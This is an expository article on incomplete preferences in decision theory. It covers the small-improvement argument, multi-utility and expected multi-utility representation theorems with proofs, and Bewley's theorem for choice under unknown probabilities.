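# Multi-utility representations and Bewley's inertia rule for incomplete preferences

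## Incomplete preferences and how they differ from indifference

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for at least one pair of options, it prefers neither and does not regard them as equally good. Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete and describes an agent with a single utility function, which gives each option a number, higher for better. Theorists who drop this assumption usually use a set of utility functions instead, called a multi-utility representation, in which one option is at least as good as another only when every function gives it at least as high a number. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley, who was studying agents unsure of the probabilities they face, added the inertia rule, under which an agent keeps the status quo unless it strictly prefers the alternative.

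### Weak preference, indifference and gaps

The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≿ y, when x is at least as good as y by its lights. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, follows the usual practice and defines the other relations from this one:

- Strict preference, x ≻ y: the agent weakly prefers x to y and does not weakly prefer y to x.
- Indifference, x ∼ y: the agent weakly prefers each to the other.
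- Gap, x ∥ y: the agent weakly prefers neither to the other. Many authors call this incomparability, or a preferential gap.

Completeness is the axiom that, of any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity is the axiom that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. Most work on incomplete preferences drops completeness and keeps transitivity.

A gap resembles indifference in that both relations are symmetric and neither option is preferred. Gustafsson points out that relabelling every indifference as a gap would not make an agent with complete preferences easier to exploit. The difference appears only when one of the options becomes slightly better or worse.

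### The small-improvement test

Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, quotes a well-known case from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone is choosing between a career in corporate law, A, and a career in philosophy, B, and prefers neither. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. Call the improved job A+, a sweetening of A; the same job with a slightly lower salary would be a souring, A−. She certainly prefers A+ to A. Must she now prefer A+ to B? Chang thinks not, and if that is right, she was never indifferent in the first place. The reasoning goes like this:

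1. She prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. Suppose she were indifferent between A and B. Then by transitivity A+, being better than A, would also be better than B, which contradicts step 3.
5. So she is not indifferent between A and B. Given step 1, what remains is a gap.

Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one once it is improved, however slightly, whereas someone whose preferences don't rank the options may still have no preference after the improvement. Raleigh traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 described a woman who had no preference between her virtue and $1,000, and still had none when the offer rose to $1,500.

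The stakes can be far higher or lower than in a choice of career. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine that you can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, and then learn that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims only. You would like to have the counselling, but it hardly obliges you to save your father. In another of their examples, you are choosing between bowling and a picnic and prefer neither. If the tram fare to the picnic then rises by ten cents, it would be odd to insist that you must go bowling.

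A large enough sweetening may close a gap. If the lawyer's salary keeps doubling, at some point she may well prefer law. Lederman (2023) observes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that people who think incomplete preferences can be rational generally accept that a large enough improvement to one option will produce a preference for it. There might also be gaps that any souring, however slight, would close. Gustafsson stipulates that these count as indifference, a choice that makes little difference.

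Raleigh's own objection to the argument, which is a good one, is that step 4 uses transitivity. Someone who would rather keep completeness can start from the same three premises, conclude that the person choosing *is* indifferent between A and B, and infer that transitivity fails. The hard case shows only that completeness and transitivity cannot both hold for a person with those attitudes. It does not show which one to reject. A defender of both axioms can reject the case itself. The philosopher Donald Regan held that a fully rational person would only be uncertain which career is better. Ordinary behaviour does not obviously favour transitivity either. Raleigh cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that a significant majority of people would violate it in hard cases.

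Gustafsson's argument for transitivity takes completeness as a premise, so it doesn't help someone who denies completeness. There is a better reason to keep transitivity if the gap in the agent's preferences comes from a conflict between rankings. Suppose the agent has two rankings of the options, each complete and transitive, and weakly prefers x to y exactly when x does at least as well on both. If x does at least as well as y on both rankings, and y at least as well as z, then x does at least as well as z on both. The agent's preferences are therefore transitive, but they can be incomplete because the rankings can disagree. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe this construction as widely used in multi-criteria decision making, the study of choices among options that differ on several criteria. For such an agent, the small-improvement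 test correctly distinguishes incomplete preferences from indifference.

### Aumann's case against completeness

The classic attack on the completeness axiom is by the game theorist Robert Aumann. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), he called it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. He conceded that the other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but he found completeness, unlike the others, "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, even as a standard for rational preferences.

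Aumann gave several reasons why a person's preferences might be incomplete. Some decisions are so hypothetical that the person will never face them and may feel unable to reach an honest judgment. Others are so complex that the person would prefer not to decide. A person may also have only rough preferences. For example, you might prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if the odds were reversed, but be unwilling to name the exact odds at which you would switch.

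The cocoa case seems the most telling. One can answer the first two cases by saying that the ideal agent has thought about everything and has unlimited time to do it. But the cocoa drinker already knows what coffee, tea and cocoa taste like, and she isn't short of computing power. A complete ranking, together with the usual continuity assumption, still requires precise break-even odds at which she is indifferent, with a strict preference on either side. If she is instead undecided over a range of odds, it is hard to say what mistake she is making.

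Bales and colleagues also argue from human limits that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. There are infinitely many possible outcomes, we can perform only finitely many computations, and a theory of rationality shouldn't demand the impossible. But a short rule can completely rank infinitely many options, as "more money is better" does for sums of money. The argument therefore has force only for agents whose values can't be reduced to such a rule, though that includes most of us.

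There is a good deal of descriptive evidence, though not all of it bears directly on gaps in preferences. Cailloux and Destercke review an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues on two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw one of the programmes with a figure missing and had to say what figure would make the two equally good. Only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count someone as having a preference only if it stays the same when irrelevant features of the question change, and by that standard many people have no preference here. That is a fair reading, but people may instead have a complete ranking each time, and a different one depending on how you ask.

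*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) provides more relevant evidence, from an experiment in which some subjects could put off their decision. For most subjects who departed from rational choice by deferring, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice did. In that model, a person picks the most preferred option on the menu if there is one, and otherwise defers.

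### Choosing without a preference

One could object that people always choose something, so they must have had a preference all along. If the would-be lawyer is offered two contracts, she will sign one or walk out, which is also a choice.

People can choose between options they cannot compare. Danan, in *Dissertation Abstract*, explains that if we assume complete preferences, we can read them more or less directly from choices, since someone who selects x over y weakly prefers x to y. Without that assumption, this inference fails. Someone who neither prefers one of A and B nor is indifferent between them will still take one if they have to. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability": a person may have to choose before they have finished judging.

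Economists often use "preference" to mean whatever the agent chooses, and Lederman notes that the case for incompleteness is natural for preference as a psychological state but not for preference as revealed by choice. Defining preference by choice keeps it complete but can make it intransitive, as in Raleigh's reversed argument. Suppose an agent takes A over B on Monday, takes B over A+ on Tuesday, and never takes A when A+ is available. If we read each choice as a weak preference, then A ≿ B and B ≿ A+, so transitivity implies A ≿ A+. Yet she reliably picks A+ over A. If we instead allow that she has a gap between B and both versions of A, all three choices make sense without her having changed her mind.

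An outside observer can use the same pattern to tell indecisiveness from indifference. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, dispute the common belief that revealed preferences must be complete. They weaken a standard consistency condition on choices, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, and build a theory of choice in which behaviour can distinguish an indifferent agent from an indecisive one. Another possible sign of indecisiveness, which Cailloux and Destercke take from work by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, is a willingness to pay a small price to postpone the decision. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes separating strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness as a challenging task.

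The textbook rule is to choose an optimal option, meaning one that the agent weakly prefers to everything else available. When preferences are incomplete, there may be no such option. If the menu contains only A and B, neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. The natural fallback is to choose an undominated, or maximal, option, meaning one to which the agent strictly prefers no available alternative. Both A and B are undominated. If A− is added to the menu, it is dominated by A, while A and B remain undominated.

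With complete preferences the two standards coincide, because an agent that strictly prefers nothing to x must weakly prefer x to everything. Without completeness, an option can be undominated, meaning that the agent strictly prefers nothing to it, without being weakly preferred to everything. A finite menu always has an undominated option, but it may not have one that meets the stronger standard. If we start at any option and keep moving to one the agent strictly prefers, transitivity prevents us from returning to an earlier option, so we must eventually stop at an undominated one.

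### Two scores and four options

Suppose the would-be lawyer has two utility functions for evaluating whole careers, one that gives a lot of weight to comfort and one that gives a lot of weight to interesting work. An extra $1,000 adds some utility on both, so A+ has higher utility than A on both.

| Option | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| A− (law, slightly lower salary) | 2 | 0 |
| A (law) | 3 | 1 |
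| A+ (law, slightly higher salary) | 4 | 2 |
| B (philosophy) | 1 | 3 |

She weakly prefers one option to another when it scores at least as high on both, and strictly prefers it when at least one score is also higher. She therefore ranks the law jobs A+ ≻ A ≻ A−. Philosophy scores lower than all three on the first score and higher than all three on the second, so B has a gap with each of them. Adding the same amount t to both of A's scores leaves a gap with B as long as t lies strictly between −2 and 2. She prefers the law job to philosophy at t = 2, where it scores (5, 3), and prefers philosophy at t = −2, where the law job scores (1, −1).

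No single utility function can represent these preferences. As Bales and colleagues point out, real numbers are completely ordered, so B's number must be higher than A's, lower than A's or equal to it. A higher or lower number would imply a strict preference she does not have. An equal number would imply indifference, and because A+ must have a higher number than A, it would also imply that she prefers A+ to B.

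Our agent starts with one of the four options, and people offer her swaps. She accepts a swap only if it raises at least one score and lowers neither. An agent who accepted any undominated option could swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with a worse version of the original job (a simple money pump). Our agent is more cautious and would refuse both swaps. Whether she is coherent depends on which of three meanings of coherence we use.

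It could mean that she never ends up with something worse, by her own preferences, than what she had at the start. A more demanding standard is that she never follows a course of action when a strictly better one is available. If she starts and finishes with A− when she could have got A, she meets the first standard but not the second. If she can always keep what she started with, meeting the second standard guarantees meeting the first, because finishing with something worse would mean passing over a better option. A third possible meaning is that a single utility function describes her. No such function captures all her preferences, but for any given series of offers, one might still account for everything she does. The question is which of these standards an agent meets if it trades only when both scores favour the trade.

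## Representing an incomplete ranking by a set of utility functions

The would-be lawyer's preferences follow from her two scores. Representation theorems go in the opposite direction. They show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, some set of utility functions fits them exactly. When the options are not lotteries, these axioms can be very weak. The ranking only has to be a preorder, which means that it is transitive and reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself).

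### What a single function preserves

Aumann kept the single utility function but asked less of it. Call u a one-way utility if, for all options x and y:

- x ≻ y implies u(x) > u(y), and
- x ∼ y implies u(x) = u(y).

Both conditions let us use preferences to infer how the numbers compare, but not the reverse. Economists usually call such a function a Richter–Peleg representation, after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, who in 1966 and 1970 respectively gave conditions under which one exists.

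The sum of the lawyer's two scores is a one-way utility. The totals are 2 for A−, 4 for A, 6 for A+ and 4 for B, so the three law jobs are in the right order. If she always takes the job with the highest total, she will never pass over a job she strictly prefers, because that job would have a higher total. The same is true of any one-way utility, and Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls this the main merit of Aumann's approach.

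But the totals fill the gaps in her ranking, as any single function must. A and B tie at 4, and A+ has a higher total than B. A one-way utility gives us a completion of her preferences, which is a complete ranking that keeps every strict preference and fills the gaps. Other one-way utilities fill them differently. If we count the first score three times, for instance, B ties with A− at 6 instead of with A.

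Gorno and Monteiro (2021), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, show that if a preorder has a one-way utility, then for any menu it has one whose highest values on that menu fall on exactly the undominated options. For a menu of A, A+ and B, one such function is a quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second, which gives A+ and B 2.5 each and A 1.5. If we remove A+, A becomes undominated, but the function still gives it a lower value than B. We would need another function for this smaller menu, which is a good reason to use a set of functions from the start.

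A one-way utility may also fail to exist. Every preorder has a completion, by Szpilrajn's theorem, but there may be no real-valued function that represents it. Suppose that each option is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and that an agent compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. For each first number t, she strictly prefers (t, 1) to (t, 0), so a one-way utility would have to leave an interval between the values of these two options. The intervals for different values of t cannot overlap, and each contains a rational number. But there are uncountably many values of t and only countably many rational numbers, so no one-way utility exists. This agent's preferences are complete, so the problem is not due to incompleteness.

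The problem also affects a ranking that people might want to use, which compares infinite streams of well-being with one number for each generation. It seems fair to be indifferent when two generations swap places, and to prefer a stream that gives some generation more and no generation less. These principles leave many pairs of streams unranked. Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no single function respects both principles, and Gorno and Monteiro point out that such a function would be precisely a one-way utility for the incomplete ranking. But every preorder on a finite or countable set of options has a one-way utility.

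### One function for every option

A multi-utility representation uses a set U of functions, and its definition runs in both directions:

x ≿ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

As with the lawyer's two scores, the agent strictly prefers one option to another when every utility function in the set assigns it at least as high a number and at least one assigns it a higher number. The agent cannot rank two options when some functions assign a higher number to the first and others to the second, and is indifferent when every function assigns them equal numbers.

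McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, credit the general concept of a multi-utility representation to a 2002 paper by Efe Ok. They trace the idea further back to Bewley's 1986 work and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who envisaged a utility function with several components but did not develop it.

It turns out that every preorder has a multi-utility representation. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, attribute this result to Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*. It takes only a few lines to prove. For each option z, define an indicator function that marks the options at least as good as z:

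u_z(x) = 1 if x ≿ z, and u_z(x) = 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose that x ≿ y. Whenever y ≿ z, transitivity gives x ≿ z. So whenever u_z(y) is 1, u_z(x) is 1 as well, and therefore u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z.
2. Suppose instead that u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z. This must hold for z = y in particular. By reflexivity u_y(y) = 1, so u_y(x) = 1 too, which means that x ≿ y.

For the lawyer's four jobs, the construction gives four functions:

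| Option | At least as good as A−? | At least as good as A? | At least as good as A+? | At least as good as B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A− | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A+ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A's number is higher than A−'s in the second column and is never lower, so she prefers A to A−. A's number is higher than B's in the first column but lower in the last, so she does not rank A and B against each other.

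The proof is easy because the functions just restate her ranking in zeros and ones. Nobody would think that the last column measures something she cares about. Transitivity and reflexivity are also necessary, since any set of functions produces a ranking with both properties. So if an agent has a multi-utility representation, we can conclude only that its preferences form a preorder.

The functions in a multi-utility representation need not be one-way utilities either. The last column gives all three law jobs a zero, so someone who maximized it when choosing between A− and A might pick A−. If the ranking has a one-way utility f, Alcantud and colleagues show that we can avoid this by replacing each function v in the representation with all the functions v + αf, where α is a positive fraction. Each new function is a one-way utility, because f adds a strict advantage wherever she has a strict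 preference. The new set also preserves the gaps in her ranking, because if v gives x a lower number than y, so does v + αf once α is small enough.

### How many functions, and whether they can be continuous

We don't need four functions for the four jobs, since the lawyer's original two scores represent the ranking just as well. The order dimension of an incomplete ranking is the smallest number of complete orderings whose shared comparisons reproduce it. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, notes that for finitely many options, this number is also the smallest number of utility functions that can represent the ranking.

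Any gap requires at least two functions, and some rankings require many more. Suppose that someone is ranking bundles of three books, and weakly prefers one bundle to another exactly when it contains every book in the other. She has a gap between book 1 alone and the pair {2, 3}, so some function must give book 1 the higher number. Likewise, some function must give book 2 a higher number than {1, 3}. Could one function do both jobs? The pair {2, 3} contains book 2, and {1, 3} contains book 1, so we would have

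u({1}) > u({2, 3}) ≥ u({2}) > u({1, 3}) ≥ u({1}),

which is impossible. The same argument applies to any two of the books, so she needs a separate function for each. Three are enough: for each book, take the function that equals 1 if the bundle contains it and 0 if not. With n books, she needs n functions.

When options vary continuously, as salaries do, continuous utility functions are also desirable, but indicator functions have jumps. Evren and Ok found that a continuous multi-utility representation exists under surprisingly weak conditions, except when the set of utility functions must be finite.

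If the lawyer's two scores can take any values, no finite set of continuous one-way utilities can represent her preferences. She strictly prefers (1, 0) to (0, 0), because the first option is better on one score and equal on the other. But if we lower the first option's second score by any amount, however small, she can no longer compare the two. If a finite set of continuous one-way utilities represented her preferences, she would strictly prefer one option to another exactly when it had a higher value on every function. Because the functions are continuous and finite in number, a small enough change to the preferred option would leave all of its values higher. Her preference for (1, 0) would then survive a small enough cut to its second score, which contradicts the example.

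The general result relies on David Schmeidler's 1971 theorem about connected spaces, which do not split into separate pieces (a line and a plane are both connected). On such a space, preferences are complete if the agent has at least one strict preference, strict preferences persist under small enough changes to the options, and weak preferences persist in the limit. Alcantud and colleagues conclude that no finite set of continuous one-way utilities can represent incomplete preferences on a connected space. One alternative is to use the infinite set of all weighted averages of the two scores with both weights positive. Another is to keep only the two scores, although each gives equal values to some options that the agent strictly ranks.

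### Lotteries

A lottery assigns probabilities to prizes. Since lotteries are options like any other, the indicator functions work for them too, but they have nothing to do with expected utility. What we want is a set of functions defined on prizes, such that an agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

E_u(p) ≥ E_u(q) for every u in U,

where E_u(p) is the average of u over the prizes, weighted by their probabilities in p. This is an expected multi-utility representation.

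Aumann's 1962 paper looked for a single one-way utility of this kind, and one of its theorems was false as it stood. In 1964, Aumann showed that the theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. The full two-way result came from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which appeared in a journal in 2004. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, state it in a convenient form. The set of prizes must be compact, which any finite set is. Then an agent's preferences have an expected multi-utility representation, with a compact set of continuous functions, if and only if they are reflexive and transitive and satisfy two further axioms:

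- Independence: p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r, whatever the lottery r and whatever the weight α, as long as α lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if p₁ ≿ q₁, p₂ ≿ q₂ and so on, and the two sequences of lotteries converge to p and q, then p ≿ q.

Adding completeness to the list of axioms gives the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which a single utility function is enough. They themselves thought it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid was appropriate.

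The idea behind independence is that if a coin toss gives you r on tails whatever you choose, r shouldn't affect your choice between p and q on heads. The axiom here applies to mixtures of probabilities. McCarthy and colleagues remark that few people's preferences would satisfy it for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar in a cup.

### Why the theorem holds

With n prizes, a lottery is a list of n probabilities, so we can subtract one lottery from another, prize by prize. McCarthy and colleagues base the proof on these differences, following work by Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells.

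First, the agent's preference between two lotteries depends only on the difference between them. Suppose that p − q = p′ − q′. Then p + q′ = p′ + q, so ½p + ½q′ is the same lottery as ½p′ + ½q. By independence, she weakly prefers p to q exactly when she weakly prefers ½p + ½q′ to ½q + ½q′, and she weakly prefers p′ to q′ exactly when she weakly prefers ½p′ + ½q to ½q′ + ½q. The two pairs of mixtures are the same, so she weakly prefers p to q exactly when she weakly prefers p′ to q′.

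The size of the difference doesn't matter either. Mixing p with q shrinks the difference between them, and by independence p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)q ≿ q. We can therefore collect all the preferred differences, along with their positive multiples, into one set:

C = {λ(p − q) : λ > 0 and p ≿ q}.

The agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when p − q is in C. So far C is only a bundle of rays from the origin. Transitivity fills in the space between them. If p ≿ q and r ≿ s, then applying independence twice gives

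½p + ½r ≿ ½q + ½r ≿ ½q + ½s.

The sum of two preferred differences is therefore also a preferred difference, so C is a convex cone. Continuity makes C closed, meaning it contains its boundary.

Utility functions now come from a standard piece of geometry, the separating hyperplane theorem. If some difference d lies outside a closed convex cone, there is a flat surface through the origin with the whole cone on one side, or touching it, and d strictly on the other. Algebraically, there are numbers u₁, …, uₙ such that

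c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ ≥ 0 for every c in C, while d₁u₁ + … + dₙuₙ < 0.

If we treat these numbers as the utilities u of the n prizes, the sum for a difference p − q is E_u(p) − E_u(q). So whenever the agent weakly prefers p to q, the expected utility of p is at least that of q. When p − q = d, she does not weakly prefer p to q, and the expected utility of p is lower than that of q.

There is such a function for every difference outside the cone C, and together these functions represent the agent's preferences. If p ≿ q, every function assigns p at least as high a value as q. If not, p − q lies outside C, and at least one function assigns p a lower value than q. This proof has the same outline as the earlier one, except that it uses a function for each difference outside C instead of one for each option.

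### The cocoa drinker

Two utility functions can represent Aumann's cocoa drinker, who would not name an exact break-even point. Suppose she likes coffee most and tea least, the reverse of Aumann's version. Both functions assign 0 to tea and 1 to coffee, but one assigns 0.4 to cocoa and the other assigns 0.7.

A lottery that gives coffee with probability q, and tea otherwise, has expected utility q on both functions. So she compares q with 0.4 and with 0.7:

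| Chance of coffee | Lottery compared with cocoa |
|---|---|
| q ≥ 0.7 | She strictly prefers the lottery |
| 0.4 < q < 0.7 | She has a gap |
| q ≤ 0.4 | She strictly prefers cocoa |

At q = 0.7 the lottery ties with cocoa on one function and beats it on the other, so she strictly prefers the lottery. The gap passes the small-improvement test because raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the lottery, but she still doesn't prefer it to cocoa.

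These two break-even points determine all her preferences over lotteries with the three drinks. We write a difference between lotteries as the changes in the probabilities of coffee, cocoa and tea, in that order. Swapping cocoa for the 70% lottery gives (0.7, −1, 0.3), and swapping the 40% lottery for cocoa gives (−0.4, 1, −0.6). These differences are the two edges of her cone. Their sum is (0.3, 0, −0.3), which moves probability from tea to coffee, so her preference for coffee over tea follows from the other two. We can also derive preferences she was never asked about. For example, she prefers a lottery between coffee and tea to an even chance of cocoa or tea only if the lottery gives at least a 35% chance of coffee (half of 70%), and she prefers the even chance only if the lottery gives at most 20% (half of 40%).

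In the classical theorem, the utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit. A set of utility functions is less tightly determined, as the example shows. Suppose we add a third function, on which cocoa has utility 0.5. It is a weighted average of the first two, so whenever both of them give one lottery at least as much utility as another, the third does too. Adding it therefore doesn't change her preferences. Nor would adding a function for every value between 0.4 and 0.7.

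In general, a set of utility functions can be enlarged by including all the constant functions, then every sum with non-negative weights and every limit of such sums. McCarthy and colleagues prove, generalizing a result of Dubra and colleagues, that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when their enlarged sets are the same. For the cocoa drinker, the range from 0.4 to 0.7 stays fixed while the number of functions can vary.

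### Changing the axioms

With finitely many prizes, mixture continuity is a strong enough continuity assumption for an expected multi-utility representation. This axiom only concerns the straight line between two lotteries. It requires y to be at least as good as z whenever every mixture of x and y that contains some x is strictly better than z. Dubra and colleagues left open whether this weaker axiom is also enough with infinitely many prizes. McCarthy and colleagues showed that it isn't by constructing preferences that satisfy independence and mixture continuity but have no expected multi-utility representation. Such preferences exist because, in a space with uncountably many dimensions, a cone can contain its boundary along every straight line and still not be closed in the sense that the hyperplane theorem requires.

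They also showed that an extra axiom, countable domination, rules out such cases. Roughly, it requires a countable list of preferred differences such that every preferred difference is at most finitely many times as large as one on the list. It's hard to imagine a practical decision where this fails, so I wouldn't treat the counterexample as an objection to using sets of utility functions.

Evren starts from strict preference instead. The agent strictly prefers one lottery to another when *every* function in a compact set gives the first a strictly higher expected utility. For the cocoa drinker this changes only the end points. At q = 0.7 the lottery and cocoa tie on one function, so she now has a gap there, and her strict preference begins just above 0.7. Her strict preferences still hold after small changes, as Schmeidler's theorem leads us to expect, but her weak preferences no longer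 hold in the limit.

The advantage of Evren's version is that every function in the set is a one-way utility. This isn't true in the version of Dubra and colleagues, where the function that assigns 0.4 to cocoa gives the same number to the 40% lottery, though she strictly prefers cocoa. If we add all weighted averages of Evren's functions to the set, and the menu includes all mixtures of its lotteries, then a lottery on the menu is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some function in the set.

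If the agent cannot choose mixtures, an undominated prize may not maximize any weighted average of the utility functions. Suppose that three prizes score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two functions. The third is incomparable to each of the others, so it is undominated. Yet no weighted average ranks it first, because one of the other two always gets at least 0.5. If the agent can toss a fair coin between the first two prizes, the toss scores 0.5 on both functions and dominates the third prize.

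Hara and colleagues drop transitivity and find that independence and reflexivity alone still yield a representation, though it uses a collection of groups of utility functions. The agent weakly prefers p to q when each group contains at least one function that gives p at least as much expected utility as q. If every group has a single member, this is the familiar rule that all the functions must give p at least as much expected utility as q. If there is only one group, the rule is much more permissive, because only one function has to do so.

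Under the permissive rule, the cocoa drinker weakly prefers the lottery to cocoa and cocoa to the lottery at q = 0.5, because one function favours each. She is therefore indifferent between them, and the same is true at q = 0.6. But she strictly prefers the 60% lottery to the 50% lottery, so her indifference is not transitive. Raleigh raised this possibility against the small-improvement argument. The same two functions give her complete but intransitive preferences under this rule, and transitive preferences with gaps under the other. Intransitivity has some odd effects, though. Hara and colleagues show that a risk-averse agent with complete but intransitive preferences will want to diversify between two assets but may not want to diversify among three.

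One can also keep completeness and transitivity and drop continuity. Melvin Hausner and James Wendel studied this case in 1952. The utility functions are then ranked by priority, and later ones only break ties left by earlier ones.

Some recent work extends the theorem to new settings. Aryal builds a cone of preferred differences without lotteries, by treating a swap of option a for option b as a formal difference, b − a, and adding such swaps together. The admissible utility functions are those that give every favourable swap a non-negative value. For the lawyer, these are all the functions with u(A−) ≤ u(A) ≤ u(A+) and any value for u(B). With finitely many options, a finite list of linear inequalities therefore describes the entire set. The geometry is the same as before, but without lotteries we can't learn anything about the agent from the sizes of the differences, because any numbers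 in the right order will do.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply the theorem to groups in which each person has a set of utility functions. Earlier work by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had assumed that the group weakly prefers whatever all its members weakly prefer. Each of the group's utility functions must then be a weighted sum of functions, one from each member. But the group could still ignore most of the possible combinations, and so have far fewer gaps than its members. Kurata and Nakamura add a second principle, that if no member thinks p is at least as good as q, the group shouldn't think so either. If there is a pair of outcomes that all the members' functions rank the same way, every combination of functions must then appear, suitably weighted, in the group's set. When all the members have the same set, the two principles together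 require the group to adopt it, which seems right because aggregation shouldn't resolve gaps that all the members share.

Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, extends the approach to acts whose consequences are quantum effects, roughly the possible results of measurements. Each function in the representation then combines a probability distribution over states of the world with a quantum state. (Sets of probabilities also appear in Bewley's theorem, which has nothing quantum about it.)

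### What the functions are not

The theorems don't support treating the functions as parts of the agent, such as two desires or two members of an inner committee. Kurata and Nakamura use a construction, much like the one in Alcantud and colleagues, that replaces an agent's functions with different ones without changing any preference. For the cocoa drinker, we can replace the functions that give cocoa 0.4 and 0.7 with all the functions that give it a value strictly between those numbers. The lottery still has to offer at least a 70% chance of coffee to do at least as well as cocoa on every function. So the old and new sets represent exactly the same preferences but have no function in common. If one of these sets describes what is going on in her head, we need evidence other than her preferences to find out which.

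Properties of an agent's preferences may not carry over to the individual functions that represent them. Duarte considers the condition that how an agent compares two consequences should not depend on the state of the world in which they occur. The agent's preferences can satisfy this condition while some of the functions violate it, so Duarte has to impose a stronger condition directly on the functions.

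The functions also do not determine what the agent will choose between options she does not rank. If the cocoa drinker can trade her cocoa for a 55% chance of coffee, neither option dominates the other, and either choice is consistent with the representation.

Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, deal with this by describing an agent with two relations. The first contains the comparisons the agent is sure of, and may be incomplete. The second records what the agent actually chooses from each pair, so it is complete but may be intransitive. They require the second relation to preserve the agent's sure preferences and indifferences. They also require the two relations to be consistent in the sense that if the agent would choose x over y, and is sure that y is at least as good as z, then she would choose x over z. For example, if the cocoa drinker would keep her cocoa when offered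 a 55% chance of coffee, she would also keep it when offered 50%. Whether she keeps it at 55% is a further fact about her that we cannot work out from 0.4 and 0.7.

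## Bewley's theorem for unknown probabilities

The cocoa drinker knows the odds of every lottery, so the gaps in her preferences come from her tastes. People may also fail to rank two options because they don't know the odds. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where people know the probabilities and "uncertainty" for situations where they don't. A spin of a fair roulette wheel involves only risk, whereas a bet on whether a new technology will succeed involves uncertainty. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) made the distinction precise by dropping completeness from standard axioms for choice under uncertainty. He also added the inertia rule.

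### Acts and states

Bewley worked in a setting that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. It starts with a list of states of the world, exactly one of which is true. An act assigns a lottery to each state. For example, an act might give you a 50% chance of $100 if it rains tomorrow, and $20 for certain if it doesn't. You know the odds of the lottery, but you may have no idea how likely rain is.

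A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so it involves risk but no uncertainty. We can also mix two acts state by state. In each state, an equal mixture of f and g gives a 50% chance of f's lottery and a 50% chance of g's.

If the agent's preferences are complete, the axioms of Anscombe and Aumann imply that the agent maximizes expected utility, using one utility function for the prizes and one probability distribution over the states. The distribution describes how the agent is willing to bet and need not match any objective frequency.

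### The theorem and its axioms

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, prove a version of Bewley's theorem that allows infinitely many states. It uses six conditions:

- Preorder: the agent's preferences are reflexive and transitive.
- Monotonicity: if f's lottery is at least as good as g's in every state, then f ≿ g.
- Continuity: if a changing mixture of two acts stays at least as good as h (or at least as bad), so does its limit.
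- Non-triviality: the agent strictly prefers some act to some other act.
- Independence: as with lotteries, mixing f and g with a third act in the same proportions doesn't change how the agent ranks them.
- Completeness for constant acts: the agent has no gaps between constant acts.

An agent's preferences satisfy all six if and only if there are a non-constant utility function u and a closed, convex, non-empty set P of probability distributions over the states such that

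f ≿ g if and only if EU_p(f) ≥ EU_p(g) for every p in P.

Here EU_p(f) is the expected utility of f when the states have the probabilities in p. In this Bewley preference, the agent has a single utility function and weakly prefers one act to another only when the first has at least as much expected utility under every probability distribution in the set.

Completeness for constant acts, together with independence and continuity, lets us apply the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern to ordinary lotteries, so the agent has a single utility function. Completeness also rules out gaps in her preferences like the cocoa drinker's.

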